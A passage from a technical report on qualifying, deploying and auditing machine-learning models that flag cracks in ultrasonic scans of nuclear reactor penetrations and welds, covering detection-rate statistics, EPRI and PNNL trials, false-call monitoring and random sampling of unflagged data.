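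The usual 95 percent lower bound is the value of a at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance:

aⁿ = 0.05, so a = 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were lower, a perfect score would be even less likely. The table gives the bound for several tests and the chance that a model with a known weakness would pass.

| Flaws tested, with no misses | 95% lower bound on detection | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% |
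|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 60% | 35% |
| 29 | 90% | 23% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 99% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A perfect score on n flaws rules out miss rates above roughly 3/n, so halving that limit takes about twice as many flaws. With 1.56 flaws per head, as in the earlier examples, a model could find all 29 flaws in a test and still miss a flaw in about one head in six. The American guidelines for steam generator software require less evidence, since finding 11 out of 11 flaws is enough to demonstrate 80 percent detection with 90 percent confidence.

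These bounds apply only to flaws like those in the test. Strictly, the tested flaws should be a random sample of the flaws the model will be used to find, but they almost never are. The bound is conservative if the tested flaws are harder to detect than those a plant is likely to have, and a test that leaves out a type of flaw gives no bound for that type.

A pooled score can also hide how few flaws of one type were tested. Suppose a test has 59 flaws, of which 10 are cracks around the tube, and the model flags them all. The lower bound on the detection rate is 95 percent for the mixture but only 74 percent for those 10 cracks. Demonstrating 95 percent for each of four flaw types would take 59 flaws of each type, or 236 in total. Virtual flaws are attractive because physical specimens are expensive, but a perfect score on virtual flaws applies to real ones only if the inserted signals are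 realistic.

Repeat scans, like repeat readings of one flaw, add little information because 60 recordings of 10 cracks may be closer to 10 independent trials than to 60.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose a vendor submits three models, each with a true detection rate of 95 percent, to tests of 29 flaws. Each has a 23 percent chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 54 percent. A qualification body should therefore record failed attempts and consider them alongside the pass. It should also use different flaws each time, since developers who know which flaw caused a failure can add similar examples to the training data. The next model may then pass without detecting other flaws any better.

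A single detection rate may also be too crude for deciding whether to leave data unread. With enough flaws of different sizes, analysts can estimate a POD curve, which gives the chance of detection at each size. PNNL advises that when POD estimates have several uses, it may help to tailor the method to each. For flag-only review, the most useful estimate is the chance of flagging a crack just large enough to become dangerous before the next inspection.

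### EPRI's mock qualification

EPRI tested whether its penetration model could pass the flag check by running it on more than five times the data that a traditional American procedure qualification requires. The specimens had small and deep flaws, flaws starting at the inner and outer surfaces, and networks of fine cracks. Some flaws ran along the tube, some around it and some at an angle. The model flagged every flawed region. Its flag rates on these flaw-dense specimens ranged from 13 to 59 percent.

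Software that flags 59 percent of regions could flag every flaw in a small set by chance. If it flagged regions at random at a rate F, it would flag all of n flaws with probability Fⁿ. At 59 percent, that probability is 21 percent for three flaws, 0.5 percent for 10 and about two in 10 million for 29. At 13 percent, it is 0.2 percent even for three flaws. Random flagging is therefore not a plausible explanation for a perfect score on a large set of flaws, and the result is good evidence that the model recognises many of them.

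The model could still have flagged a few flaws by chance. Suppose 30 percent of the regions in a specimen contain flaws and the model flags all of them. To flag 59 percent of all regions, it must also flag about 41 percent of the sound ones. If the model does not recognise a flaw, something else in the same region may still trigger a flag, such as a rough weld boundary or the edge of a neighbouring crack. The flag check would count this as a success.

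Let g be the chance that the model recognises a flaw from its own signal, and let f again be the chance that it flags a region for some other reason. If the two are independent, the detection rate is

a = g + (1 − g)f.

With g = 0.90 and f = 0.41, the model flags 94 percent of the flaws in the test. At a plant where f is 0.02, the same model flags 90 percent. The higher rate in the test raises the chance of a perfect score on 29 flaws from 5 percent to 17 percent. The effect is much larger for a rare flaw type that the model does not recognise at all. If the specimen contained three such flaws, the model would have a 7 percent chance of flagging all three, but at the plant it would flag each one only 2 percent of the time.

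This example assumes the share of regions that are flawed. EPRI notes that its results still showed the model could distinguish flawed from sound regions, and the smaller the flawed share was, the more sound metal the model must have flagged. A qualification body can resolve the uncertainty by recording the flag rate on sound regions separately. It can also check whether each successful flag contains the flaw's own signal, which is easier with indication boxes. It can also include specimens with only one or two flaws surrounded by ordinary metal.

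EPRI's field trial provides some evidence of how the model performs at a low flag rate. The model flagged every location that the full human analysis considered relevant. But a working plant has few flaws to find, and the human analysis may have missed some of them too. The team also retrained the model during the trial, so the field result and the mock qualification fully support each other only if they come from the same version.

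It is also unclear how strong a bound the mock qualification supports, because EPRI gives the amount of data as a multiple, without the number of distinct flaws. The lower bound would be 98 percent if the data came from 150 different flaws, but close to 90 percent if they came from 30 flaws scanned five times each. In both cases, accidental flags would lower the bound for recognition.

### An independent test on dissimilar metal welds

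In work the NRC sponsored, PNNL tested Box, a commercial system made by Trueflaw. Elen and colleagues describe it as a trained model for finding flaws in welds between dissimilar metals. They used mock-ups of joints between pipes and nozzles, mostly 12 to 14 inches (30 to 36 cm) across, plus one of 36 inches (91 cm). Two had an extra outer layer of weld metal, of the kind plants use to reinforce damaged joints. The flaws were mainly thermal fatigue cracks, with a few notches cut by electrical discharge, and most ran around the pipe.

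The team scanned the welds from both sides, using the same procedure that produced the model's training data. It excluded scans of cast stainless steel, which had no applicable procedure. These choices make the test fair to the product, but the results may be too optimistic for a plant that uses a different set-up.

A Level III inspector compared the model's output with the known flaws under four grading rules:

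| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Detection | The indication correctly identifies a flaw |
| False call | The indication identifies something that is not a flaw |
| Reject | The indication repeats a flaw already counted, or has zero size in every direction |
| Missed detection | No indication identifies the flaw |

In one example, the model produced six indications on a specimen section with two flaws. The inspector counted two as detections and rejected the other four, three because they were further parts of a crack already counted and one because it had no size. This makes sense for counting flaws, but it understates the analyst's work, because someone has to examine the repeats to recognise them.

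The model received in April 2025 detected 92.5 percent of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Elen and colleagues give 95 percent bounds of about 81 and 99 percent for the detection rate. Any one of the three misses would have been enough to fail EPRI's flag check if the flaws had been within the scope of a procedure under qualification.

Precision, the proportion of counted indications that were real flaws, was 0.44, so about 56 percent of the counted indications were false, or roughly 47 false calls beside the 37 detections. The presentation also reports a false-call probability of 44 percent. This figure must have a different denominator, such as the number of sound areas graded, but the presentation does not specify one. A plant therefore cannot use it to estimate how many false flags its analysts would have to dismiss per weld.

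The test did not measure how accurately the model located flaws. Because of limitations in the location data, the team set no limit on how far an indication could be from a flaw's true position. Flag-only review depends on accurate positions, so a qualification would need to set an explicit limit.

A newer model then detected every flaw, but with more false calls. It arrived in June 2025 according to the presentation, or in July according to a poster by Elen in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. If the set again contained 40 flaws, the lower bound on the new model's detection rate is 93 percent, about the same as the old model's observed rate. The new model detected more flaws in these specimens, but the evidence that it would do so in others is modest. If the two models were equally likely to miss each of three difficult flaws, and exactly one model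 missed each flaw, the older model would account for all three misses one time in eight.

The extra false calls also leave two possible explanations for the improvement. The developers may have taught the model to distinguish flaws from sound metal better, or they may simply have lowered its threshold. Lowering the threshold can be a good choice for flag-only review, but the developers might have been able to do the same with the old model. To find out which explanation is right, testers can compare the models' detection rates at the same false-call rate, or draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each, which plots detection against false calls at every threshold. ENIQ lists ROC curves among the suitable measures of performance.

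The other experiments that Elen and colleagues describe show why detection rate alone is a poor basis for comparing models. On a pipe specimen with seven flaws, one model identified 262 of 270 images containing flaw signals and raised no false alarms. Another had a higher detection rate, identifying 268 of 269, but it also flagged 183 of 327 flaw-free images, or 56 percent. An analyst using it would have to read most of the flaw-free images as well. Both results come from only seven flaws, even though the models were tested on hundreds of images.

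If the vendor learned which three flaws the April model had missed, the same mock-ups could no longer serve as a blind test of the next model. Qualification bodies will therefore need unseen flaws for each new version of a model. ENIQ expects designing and maintaining test blocks and data sets to be the main change that machine learning brings to these bodies' work.

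## Using and monitoring the algorithm at nuclear plants

A model that has passed its qualification test still has to work on tubes that have aged in service, with data that crews collect during a busy outage. A field trial at an American plant in early 2022 and the first qualified use, at Ringhals in 2025, show how EPRI's penetration model has performed under these conditions. The detailed accounts of both cases come from EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw, which developed the model together. They know best what happened, but they also have an interest in a good result.

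### The 2022 field trial

During a scheduled outage, two teams analysed the same scans of 78 penetrations. The plant's qualified inspection vendor read all the data in the usual way. EPRI's analysts, working with Trueflaw, read only the regions that the model flagged. Trueflaw announced the trial in *AI Evaluation of Ultrasonic Test Data Successfully Completed During Field Trials* (2022). According to EPRI, the teams had contact only as directed by the plant's own inspection staff, who supplied the data and reviewed both sets of results. This separation kept the flags from influencing the vendor's reading.

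The model cut the data for review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet, and the two teams reached the same results. EPRI's analysts averaged about 4 minutes per penetration, or 5.2 hours for the head, even though they wrote down the cause of every flag. The time saved is large on every baseline cited here, but the exact amount depends on which one is used. At PNNL's 90 minutes per penetration, a full reading takes 117 hours. In a rehearsal on data from the previous outage, EPRI's team finished in 4 hours, which it compared with an analyst's baseline estimate of "nearly three days". In its February 2025 guide, EPRI cites one trial that cut the review from four days to about four hours and a utility that went from several days to under three hours.

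The agreement on detection is much weaker evidence. EPRI does not say how many flaws were in the head or how many relevant indications the vendor reported. The table shows why these numbers matter. It assumes that the model flagged everything the vendor reported and that the model's misses are independent of each other.

| Flaws the vendor reported | 95% lower bound on the model's detection rate | Chance that a model missing half of all flaws would do as well |
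|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 37% | 13% |
| 5 | 55% | 3% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.1% |

If one penetration in 50 has a flaw, as in the earlier examples, there is about an 80 percent chance that a head with 78 penetrations has no more than two flawed ones. Agreement between the two teams on a typical head therefore can't rule out a poor model, and it can't reveal a flaw that both teams missed.

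Some of the indications may have been easy to detect. In the rehearsal, the model correctly flagged places where earlier repairs had left indications buried in the metal. If those places made up most of the relevant indications in the current outage, the trial mainly tested whether the model could flag the same signals again. EPRI's analysts had also just seen those signals, which would have made them easier to recognise.

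The trial provided good evidence on workload because the flag rate came from several kilometres of data. It also showed that staff could run the software during an outage without disturbing the normal inspection. A plant that wants to use the trial as evidence that the algorithm detects flaws should ask EPRI how many distinct flaws the vendor reported and how many of them were new.

### Retraining on site

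The comparison used a retrained version of the model that EPRI's team had brought to the plant. After the outage began but before the head examination started, the team retrained the model on three files to ignore the harmless condition at the tube ends, which cut the flag rate from 5 percent to 2 percent.

The lower rate held up on the current outage's scans, so the model had not simply memorised three files. But these scans were of the same tubes, so they give little reason to expect 2 percent at another plant.

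Retraining saved much less time than the original model had. At a flag rate of 5 percent, the team had already reduced days of reading to 4 hours. If reading time is proportional to the amount of flagged data, flagging 60 percent less saves another 2.4 hours. This is a small benefit for changing the model days before an inspection, when there is little time to find out what else changed.

A plant could supplement a benchmark test like EPRI's by running the old and new versions on the same scans and having an analyst read every region that only the old version flagged. For this head, the difference between 5 and 2 percent is about 210 metres of data, which would take roughly 8 hours to read at the trial's pace. Most of it would show the harmless condition, but the analyst could find any real flaw that the new version had failed to flag. This check would not find a flaw that both versions missed,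 and the benchmark would reveal such a miss only if it happened to include that type of flaw.

The trial could use a new version because the plant was relying on the vendor's full reading. In a qualified inspection, the frozen-model rule means a plant must put up with harmless flags for the rest of the outage. At 5 percent, this takes a few extra hours, which seems reasonable for knowing that the model in use is the one that passed the test. At 13 percent or more, it takes longer, but a rate that far above normal is also a reason to question whether the model suits the data.

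Adding a separate filter that hides flags near the ends of the tubes would also require a new assessment, even if the model stayed the same, because the filter would change which data the analysts see, just as retraining does. The Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2016) requires an inspection company to tell the plant and the qualification body about changes to equipment, procedures or people's tasks that might require supplementary qualification. The scheme predates machine learning in these inspections, but a retrained model or a new filter would appear to be such a change.

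### Ringhals

Vattenfall, which operates Ringhals, wanted the model to screen all the data before any analyst read them, so as to shorten outages by cutting analysts' reading time. Leif Esp of EPRI, who worked on the project, told EPRI Journal that screening everything first seemed "kind of an aggressive first step". Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) names Wesdyne as the inspection company and the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) as the body that issued the qualification. In the qualification test, the model flagged every flaw in the blind specimens, and every analyst who took the test with it passed.

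Vattenfall then used the system in two consecutive outages. At first, the analysts did not trust the model and read all the data. Within several days, according to Esp, they were confident that it was not missing anything. In the second outage, they used it fully from the start. Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards*, a notice of prizes EPRI gave in February 2026, credits the work at Unit 3 with reducing the review effort by up to 95 percent.

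At Ringhals, the model's flags were compared with the analysts' own reading of the rest of the data. EPRI Journal does not describe an independent team like the one in the American trial. If the analysts could see the flags, automation bias could have made them less likely to find an unflagged flaw. Neither developer has said how many flaws were in the heads.

A few days of full reading cannot justify much confidence about misses. Suppose again that one penetration in 50 has a flaw and that an analyst who reads everything finds 80 percent of the flaws the model leaves unflagged. If the model missed half of all flaws, each penetration would have only a 0.8 percent chance of exposing a miss, because

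0.02 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.008.

The analysts would have to read about 370 penetrations, or nearly five heads, to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one missed flaw. If the model missed 10 percent of flaws, they would need to read about 1,870 penetrations, or 24 heads. The blind qualification was therefore a much better reason to trust the model than the first days of use, though those days may still have persuaded the analysts.

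The analysts had access to the whole recording, but the reported time saving suggests that they reviewed little beyond the flagged areas once they trusted the model. Cutting 90 minutes per penetration by 95 percent leaves 4.5 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that EPRI's analysts took to review flags alone. Trueflaw also describes the experts as reviewing the areas that the software highlights.

Secrecy may explain some of the missing numbers. The Swedish scheme classifies the flaws in blind specimens as secret and requires the qualification body to have confidentiality rules for its results. It also gives several independent parties access to evidence that outsiders can't see. SQC assesses the qualification, and an accredited inspection body must certify that the plant inspection matches it. Findings from these parties would be more persuasive than further statements from the developers. Vattenfall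 could also publish how much unflagged data its analysts read in the first outage and what they found, without disclosing anything about the test specimens.

Under the scheme, if an inspection finds no flaw larger than a specified size, the plant can use that size as the starting point for calculating when to inspect again. If the model missed a larger crack, the calculation would start from too small a flaw and could give the crack too much time to grow before the next inspection. The interval between inspections can be as long as 10 years.

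### False calls as an early warning

A plant cannot count the misses in its unflagged data as they happen, so it needs another sign that the model is failing. ENIQ proposes monitoring the false-call rate. A model should perform worse on data that its training set did not represent well. Because an inspection has far more sound regions than flaws, ENIQ expects this decline to appear first as extra false calls.

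The statistical part of this argument is sound. If a head has 10,000 regions and the normal flag rate is 2 percent, the model flags about 200. If regions were independent, that number would have a standard deviation of 14, so a rise to 250 would stand out in a single inspection. A fall in detection from 95 to 50 percent would add fewer than one unflagged flaw per head on average, and nobody would notice the fall. Neighbouring regions are not independent because they resemble each other, so a plant should base its limits for the flag rate on how much the rate has varied between tubes and between outages.

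As ENIQ would predict, the flag rate in EPRI's results rose to 13 percent at the plant where most scans used a probe set-up that was rare in the training data. But the model still flagged every known flawed region. The higher rate at the start of the field trial also came from a harmless condition. In both cases, the extra flags were a sign of unfamiliar data, with no known loss of detection. An alarm should therefore prompt an investigation before anyone concludes that the model has failed.

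The alarm would be more sensitive if analysts recorded why each region was flagged. In the field trial, about 13 percent of flags had no identifiable cause in the tube, which would be 26 in 200. If these unexplained flags doubled, the total would rise only to 226, less than two standard deviations above normal, but a separate count of unexplained flags would rise from 26 to 52, about five standard deviations. EPRI considered such detailed records unnecessary in routine work, but a plant that wants an early warning should keep at least a simple version of them.

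Comparisons also have to use a single model version. Elen reports that when PNNL tested two versions of Trueflaw's weld model, the newer one found every flaw but made more false calls. A plant that compared the two versions' false-call rates could have mistaken an improvement in detection for deterioration.

### A failure without false calls

The main evidence against relying on ENIQ's warning comes from research by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and PNNL. In the transfer test that Elen and colleagues describe, the network trained on saw cuts in a plate classified every image from the cracked pipe section as sound, so it missed every flaw. Its 73 percent accuracy was the share of images that were sound, 352 out of 480.

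The table compares this result with that of a network trained on the same plate but applied to a different pipe.

| Test specimen | Flaw images identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe section with three fatigue cracks | 0 of 128 | 0 of 352 |
| Pipe with three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts | 262 of 270 | 0 of 327 |

Anyone monitoring only false calls would have judged the two results equally good.

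All 128 flaw images came from three cracks, so the test shows that a silent failure can happen but not how often. The cause of the failure is also uncertain. The second pipe had fatigue cracks too, so neither the curved shape nor the change of flaw type can fully explain it. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023), a longer study based on the same specimens, found that networks trained on saw cuts could generalise well to other flaws if nothing, such as a weld in the path of the sound, confused the signal. The presentation labels one crack in the pipe section as small and another as lying inside the weld.

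A simple model of the scores shows when false calls give a warning. Suppose sound regions score 0 on average and flaws score 3.7, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm flags every score above 2.05.

| Change in the data | Sound regions flagged | Flaws flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 95% |
| Noise raises the standard deviation to 1.5 and lowers the average flaw score to 2.7 | 9% | 67% |
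| All scores rise by 1 | 15% | 99.6% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.1% | 74% |
| A new type of flaw has an average score of 1, and sound regions are unchanged | 2% | 15% |

ENIQ's warning works when noise raises all the scores, even though the model is then flagging more flaws than before. But if all the scores fall, perhaps because a poorly coupled probe weakens the signals, a plant that watches only for an increase would welcome the lower flag rate. Plants should therefore set a lower limit as well as an upper one, and treat a drop from 200 flags to 10 as at least as worrying as a rise to 400.

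A lower limit on the number of flags works only if the model normally raises a steady number of them. The networks trained on the plate raised no false alarms even when they worked well, so the absence of flags on the pipe section would have looked normal. This is one disadvantage of retraining a model until it flags almost nothing. The flags on weld boundaries and mechanical marks take the analyst some time to review, but they provide regular evidence that the software is responding to the data.

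Neither limit would help with a new type of flaw. The sound metal looks the same as before, so the flag rate stays at 2 percent while the model misses most of the new flaws. A plant cannot find this kind of failure by monitoring flags.

### What else to monitor

Other records can reveal problems that don't show up in the flag rate or explain why the rate has changed. Most of the checks below take only minutes, and several can run before an analyst opens the first flag.

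| What to monitor | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Poor probe contact or a gap in the scan makes a flaw signal faint or absent | Compare coverage, noise and the strength of the lateral wave and outer-surface echo with limits from the qualification scans |
| Probe set-up | The probe, spacing, frequency, angle or gain differs from the training data | Compare the settings stored in each file with the qualified range before running the model |
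| File handling | The software skips a file or prepares it incorrectly | Count the files that go in and the reports that come out, and treat a missing report as an unread tube |
| Software version | Staff install the wrong version, or a change to supporting software alters the output | Record the version, then run a stored reference scan before and after the inspection and require identical flags |
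| Scores | Scores drift without yet changing the flag rate much | Compare all scores, including those below the threshold, with the same tube's scores at the previous outage |

How scans are recorded and prepared deserves particular attention. Sun and colleagues found that differences in gain, the amplification applied to the signal, reduced their network's accuracy, so they had to rescale scans to a common setting of 40 decibels. Otherwise, a scan of the same metal would look about four times weaker at 28 decibels than at 40. They also cropped out surface noise and reversed some images so that all the flaws faced the same way. They concluded that preparing training and test data inconsistently had a major effect on accuracy. A frozen model can therefore perform worse when another program that prepares its data changes.

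EPRI's computer automatically detects compatible files and processes them. An unread file can end with no flags, just as a clean file can, so the output should distinguish between a tube in which the model found nothing and one it never screened.

The reference scan tests whether the installed software still produces its earlier results, but not whether the new outage's data are suitable. Score drift is more useful for that, especially since inspectors return to the same tubes. A shift in scores throughout the head is probably due to a change in equipment or settings. If scores rise in one place, the metal may have changed, and an analyst should look there even if the score is still below the threshold. EPRI's tool displays its results as web pages, so a plant that wants the underlying scores may have to ask for them in the contract.

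The procedure needs to state what happens when a check fails. A sensible default is for analysts to read the affected tubes in full until someone finds the cause, even if this extends the outage. The procedure should also define which results count as deviations. Under the Swedish scheme, inspection companies must report significant departures from the qualified inspection, and the plant passes technical ones to the qualification body. An unusual flag rate would fit this process well if the procedure sets limits for it.

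A plant can set its first limits before the inspection begins. EPRI suggests running the model on the previous outage's data to estimate how many analysts the plant will need. The same run provides a baseline flag rate and a set of scores for each tube. If people read all of that outage's data, the plant can also check whether the model flags everything they reported.

### The American regulator's position

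At its annual technical meeting with industry in January 2026, the NRC presented on implementing AI in nondestructive examination. The agenda (NRC, 2026) also lists industry talks on AI-assisted penetration inspections and human factors, as well as PNNL and Oak Ridge talks on research for the agency. The meeting's stated purpose was to exchange technical information, so presentations there did not create requirements for plants.

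The NRC's general position is that its existing rules can largely accommodate AI. On a web page updated in November 2026, where it now calls the technology "super intelligence", the agency cites a review, published in October 2024, of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found the framework generally sufficient, though clarification or further guidance might help in some areas. The page contains nothing specific to inspection, so a plant that wants to use flag-only review must still meet the ordinary qualification requirements.

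*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes possible next steps after the review, which identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps. One group of gaps concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, and the review also recommended guidance on testing for rare events. Both are directly relevant to screening for cracks. The NRC working group recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, such as a staff desk guide or interim guidance. Its least preferred options included new rulemaking, relying on industry standards for AI, and leaving everything unchanged.

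These are recommendations, and neither document limits flag rates or sets how much unflagged data people must read. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether an application is complete, and reports that early meetings with the agency have helped.

EPRI Journal reported in December 2025 that regulators were signalling support for current uses, which keep analysts involved, and that fully automated analysis would need substantial further evidence and changes to the rules. This is EPRI's account of the regulators' position, and it doesn't specify how much of the data the analysts read. An American plant should therefore tell the NRC which data its analysts will read and how it will monitor the rest, and ask whether the agency accepts this.

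## Auditing unflagged data by random sample

Monitoring the flags cannot reveal a type of flaw the model does not recognise, so somebody has to read unflagged data too. Reading all of it would lose the time the model saves, but inspectors can read a random sample and use it to estimate how many flaws remain in the rest.

Lawyers have a similar problem in lawsuits, where one side often has to search its files for relevant documents and hand them over. Software picks out the likely ones, reviewers read those, and nobody reads the rest. A 2018 US court opinion, *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, calls the rejected documents the null set. It defines elusion as the fraction of them that are relevant, which lawyers estimate from a random sample. The defendants had proposed a weaker check, in which the parties would discuss further searches if the other side reasonably believed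 that documents were missing. But people who have never seen the null set have little basis for that belief, just as a plant manager who has seen only flagged items has little basis for suspecting missed defects.

### The procedure

An inspection audit needs six steps:

1. Define the unit of data, such as a fixed length of scan.
2. List every unit that the model did not flag.
3. Draw a random sample from the list after the model has run.
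4. Have a qualified analyst read the sample without knowing that the units were unflagged.
5. Establish whether each reported indication really is a flaw.
6. Apply a rule, written before the draw, that states which results require action.

The choice of unit matters because a crack can extend over several units. Suppose a missed crack covers three of 9,800 unflagged regions and the auditor samples 300. Each sampled region represents about 33, so the auditor would count one crack found as 33 missed cracks. But the chance of drawing at least one of the crack's three regions is about 9 percent, three times the chance for a single region, so the estimate would be about three times too high on average. To prevent this, the auditor can assign each flaw to the region containing its midpoint and count the flaw only if the sample includes that region. If the model flagged any part of the crack, it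 makes sense to treat the whole crack as flagged.

The list of regions to sample from should come from the scan plan. If the software skips a file, that file's regions never appear in the output, so a sample drawn from the output cannot include them. The list should also include data removed before the model runs. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) criticises legal vendors who test only their software and ignore the documents that a keyword search had already excluded. In its example, the software finds 80 percent of the relevant documents it receives, but the whole process, from keyword search to human review, finds only 42 percent. A badly set gate or noise filter could cause the same kind of loss in an inspection.

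Staff should lock the model's output before anyone draws the sample, because people who know which regions an auditor will read may take more care with them. Someone outside the project can then supply the starting number for the random-number generator, and the plant should record it so that others can repeat the draw.

Sampling whole tubes works badly if missed flaws cluster, although it gives the analyst fewer files to open. Suppose the 9,800 regions come from a head with 78 penetrations, and all six missed flaws are in one tube. Three tubes picked at random have a 4 percent chance of including that tube. The same amount of data, about 377 regions picked at random from the whole head, has a 21 percent chance of including at least one of the flaws.

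An analyst who knows that a region was unflagged expects to find nothing there. Grossman and Cormack compare such readings to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer only when the questioner knew the answer. Neither the analyst nor the person who hands over the audit file should therefore know which regions were flagged. The *Validation Protocol Order* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020), from an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, shows how to arrange this. It requires a party to mix 300 documents that its review marked relevant with up to 2,500 that it rejected. An expert then reads them with nothing to show which group each document came from.

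An inspection audit can mix flagged and unflagged regions in the same way and hide every flag from the analyst. A file with 300 unflagged regions and all 200 flagged ones would contain the six known flaws, which would give the analyst some reason to keep looking. It would also provide a second reading of the 194 flags that the first analyst dismissed. The audit analyst should not have worked on the original review and needs to see enough data around each region to judge it.

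The audit analyst may report flaws that aren't there. If the analyst wrongly reports 2 percent of sound regions, 300 sound regions will yield six reports, and scaling those up would give an estimate of 196 missed flaws in a head that has none. Someone therefore has to check each report against earlier scans, or rescan the region with a different probe, before counting it as a missed flaw.

Doubtful cases are easier to settle in other fields. EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure 8* (2015) describes software that classifies buried metal as probable munitions or as harmless, and a crew can settle a doubtful case by digging. Some reports on a reactor tube will stay undecided, so the audit should give its result with and without them. One confirmed flaw in 300 sampled regions implies about 33 missed flaws, and counting one undecided report as a flaw too would raise that estimate to about 65.

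Analysts need a rule for acting on the result before they read the sample, because people can easily explain away a bad result. They may decide that the flaw was too small to count, or ask for another 300 regions, which would halve the estimate if they were clean. Where a miss could have severe consequences, a sensible rule is that analysts must read the rest of the head if they confirm one flaw within the procedure's scope. One flaw found in 300 regions is consistent with anything from 1 to about 180 missed flaws, so the estimate is too imprecise to justify a more lenient rule.

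Under the peanut farmers' order, the kind of document missed also matters. The review must continue if the rejected documents still include a substantial number of relevant ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates. Similarly, a plant should worry far more about a deep crack of a kind the model has never flagged than about another shallow crack of a familiar kind.

### How many regions to read

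Take the earlier file with 200 flagged regions, 6 confirmed flaws and 9,800 unread regions. If x of the N unread regions contain flaws, the chance that a random sample of n includes none of them is approximately

(1 − n/N)^x.

With two flawed regions and a sample of 300, the chance of missing both is 0.969², or 94 percent, so the audit has a 6 percent chance of including a flaw. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, 1 − n/N has to fall to the square root of 0.05, or 0.224. That requires a sample of about 7,600 regions, or 78 percent of the unread data.

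A sample with no flaws still sets an upper limit on the share of unflagged regions that are flawed. By the 3/n rule used for qualification tests, the limit for 300 clean regions is about 1 percent, or 98 of 9,800. The exact limit is 95 because the sample comes from a finite list. The table gives exact limits at 95 percent confidence, assuming the audit analyst misses nothing. The hours assume 42 seconds per region, based on 117 hours for a full reading of 10,000 regions.

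| Regions sampled | Reading time | Chance of including a flaw if there are 2 | Chance if there are 6 | Flaws that could remain after a clean sample | Lowest detection rate consistent with a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.5 hours | 6% | 17% | 95 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | 19% | 48% | 27 | 18% |
| 2,400 | 28 hours | 43% | 81% | 10 | 38% |
| 5,000 | 59 hours | 76% | 99% | 4 | 60% |
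| 7,609 | 89 hours | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1 | 86% |

Lawyers often use a sample of about 2,400. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules for Technology-Assisted Review*, trace what they call an "odd fixation" on 2,399 to the sample needed to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. For 9,800 regions, a margin of 2 percentage points is 196 flaws. Grossman and Cormack write that a sample of this size gives only a coarse estimate of the share of relevant documents found, and conclude that it may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. The table supports their conclusion, since a clean sample of 2,400 would make it very unlikely that the model had missed dozens of flaws, but the model could still have missed 10 of 16.

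### Flaw density and detection rate

After a clean sample of 300, a plant could truthfully state, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99 percent of the unflagged regions are sound. The same sample is compatible with a model that flagged only 6 of 104 flaws, a detection rate of about 6 percent. The first figure describes the density of flaws in the unflagged data and the second describes how well the model finds flaws. Let F be the number of flaws found through flags, M the number of unflagged regions and e the share of those that are flawed. Then

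detection rate = F / (F + eM).

If 1 percent of the unflagged items are flawed, the estimated number of missed flaws (eM) is 98. The flags led to 6 flaws, so the detection rate is about 6 percent. If they had led to 180, the rate would be 65 percent at the same density. With only 6 found, a rate of 90 percent would require eM to be below 0.67, which means no missed flaws. Reviewers could establish that only by reading nearly all the unflagged data.

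Lee and Podolny give lawyers the same warning in *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*. A low elusion rate may show that a search was adequate, but if the collection had few relevant documents to begin with, it may mean that the search needs changing. *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case whose opinion is on FindLaw, is an example. In March 2023, Deal Genius produced 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two more relevant ones.

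That is a density below 0.1 percent, but scaled up it implies about 490 relevant documents in the null set. If the search had found only the 54, it had found about 10 percent of the relevant documents. Two finds are too few for a firm estimate. The 95 percent interval for the number remaining runs from about 60 to 1,800, but even 60 would mean the search had missed more than half.

Combining audits from several heads helps, but slowly. If ten heads like the one in the example each yield 300 clean regions, the upper limit on missed flaws across all ten is still about 98, because the auditors have read the same share of the data, 3 percent. But the flags have now led to 60 flaws, so the lower bound on the detection rate rises from 6 to 38 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 1,860 flaws found through flags, or about 1,200 heads at the 1.56 flaws per head assumed earlier.

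Combined audits must also cover a single version of the model, used on similar data. This is easiest with frozen models, the only kind ASTM's guide covers. A foundry that finds thousands of flaws a year could estimate a model's detection rate from random audits. For reactor heads, an audit is mainly useful for discovering that something has gone badly wrong.

### The audit analyst's own misses

The calculations so far assume an audit analyst who finds every flaw in the sample. Let s be the chance that the analyst finds a flaw in a region they read. Each missed flaw then comes to light with probability

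s × n/N.

If s is 80 percent, a sample of 300 has a 4.8 percent chance of exposing at least one of two flaws, down from 6 percent. A clean result is consistent with up to about 122 missed flaws, because the limit of 98 has to be divided by 0.8. For a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one of the two, the sample would need about 9,500 regions, nearly the whole file.

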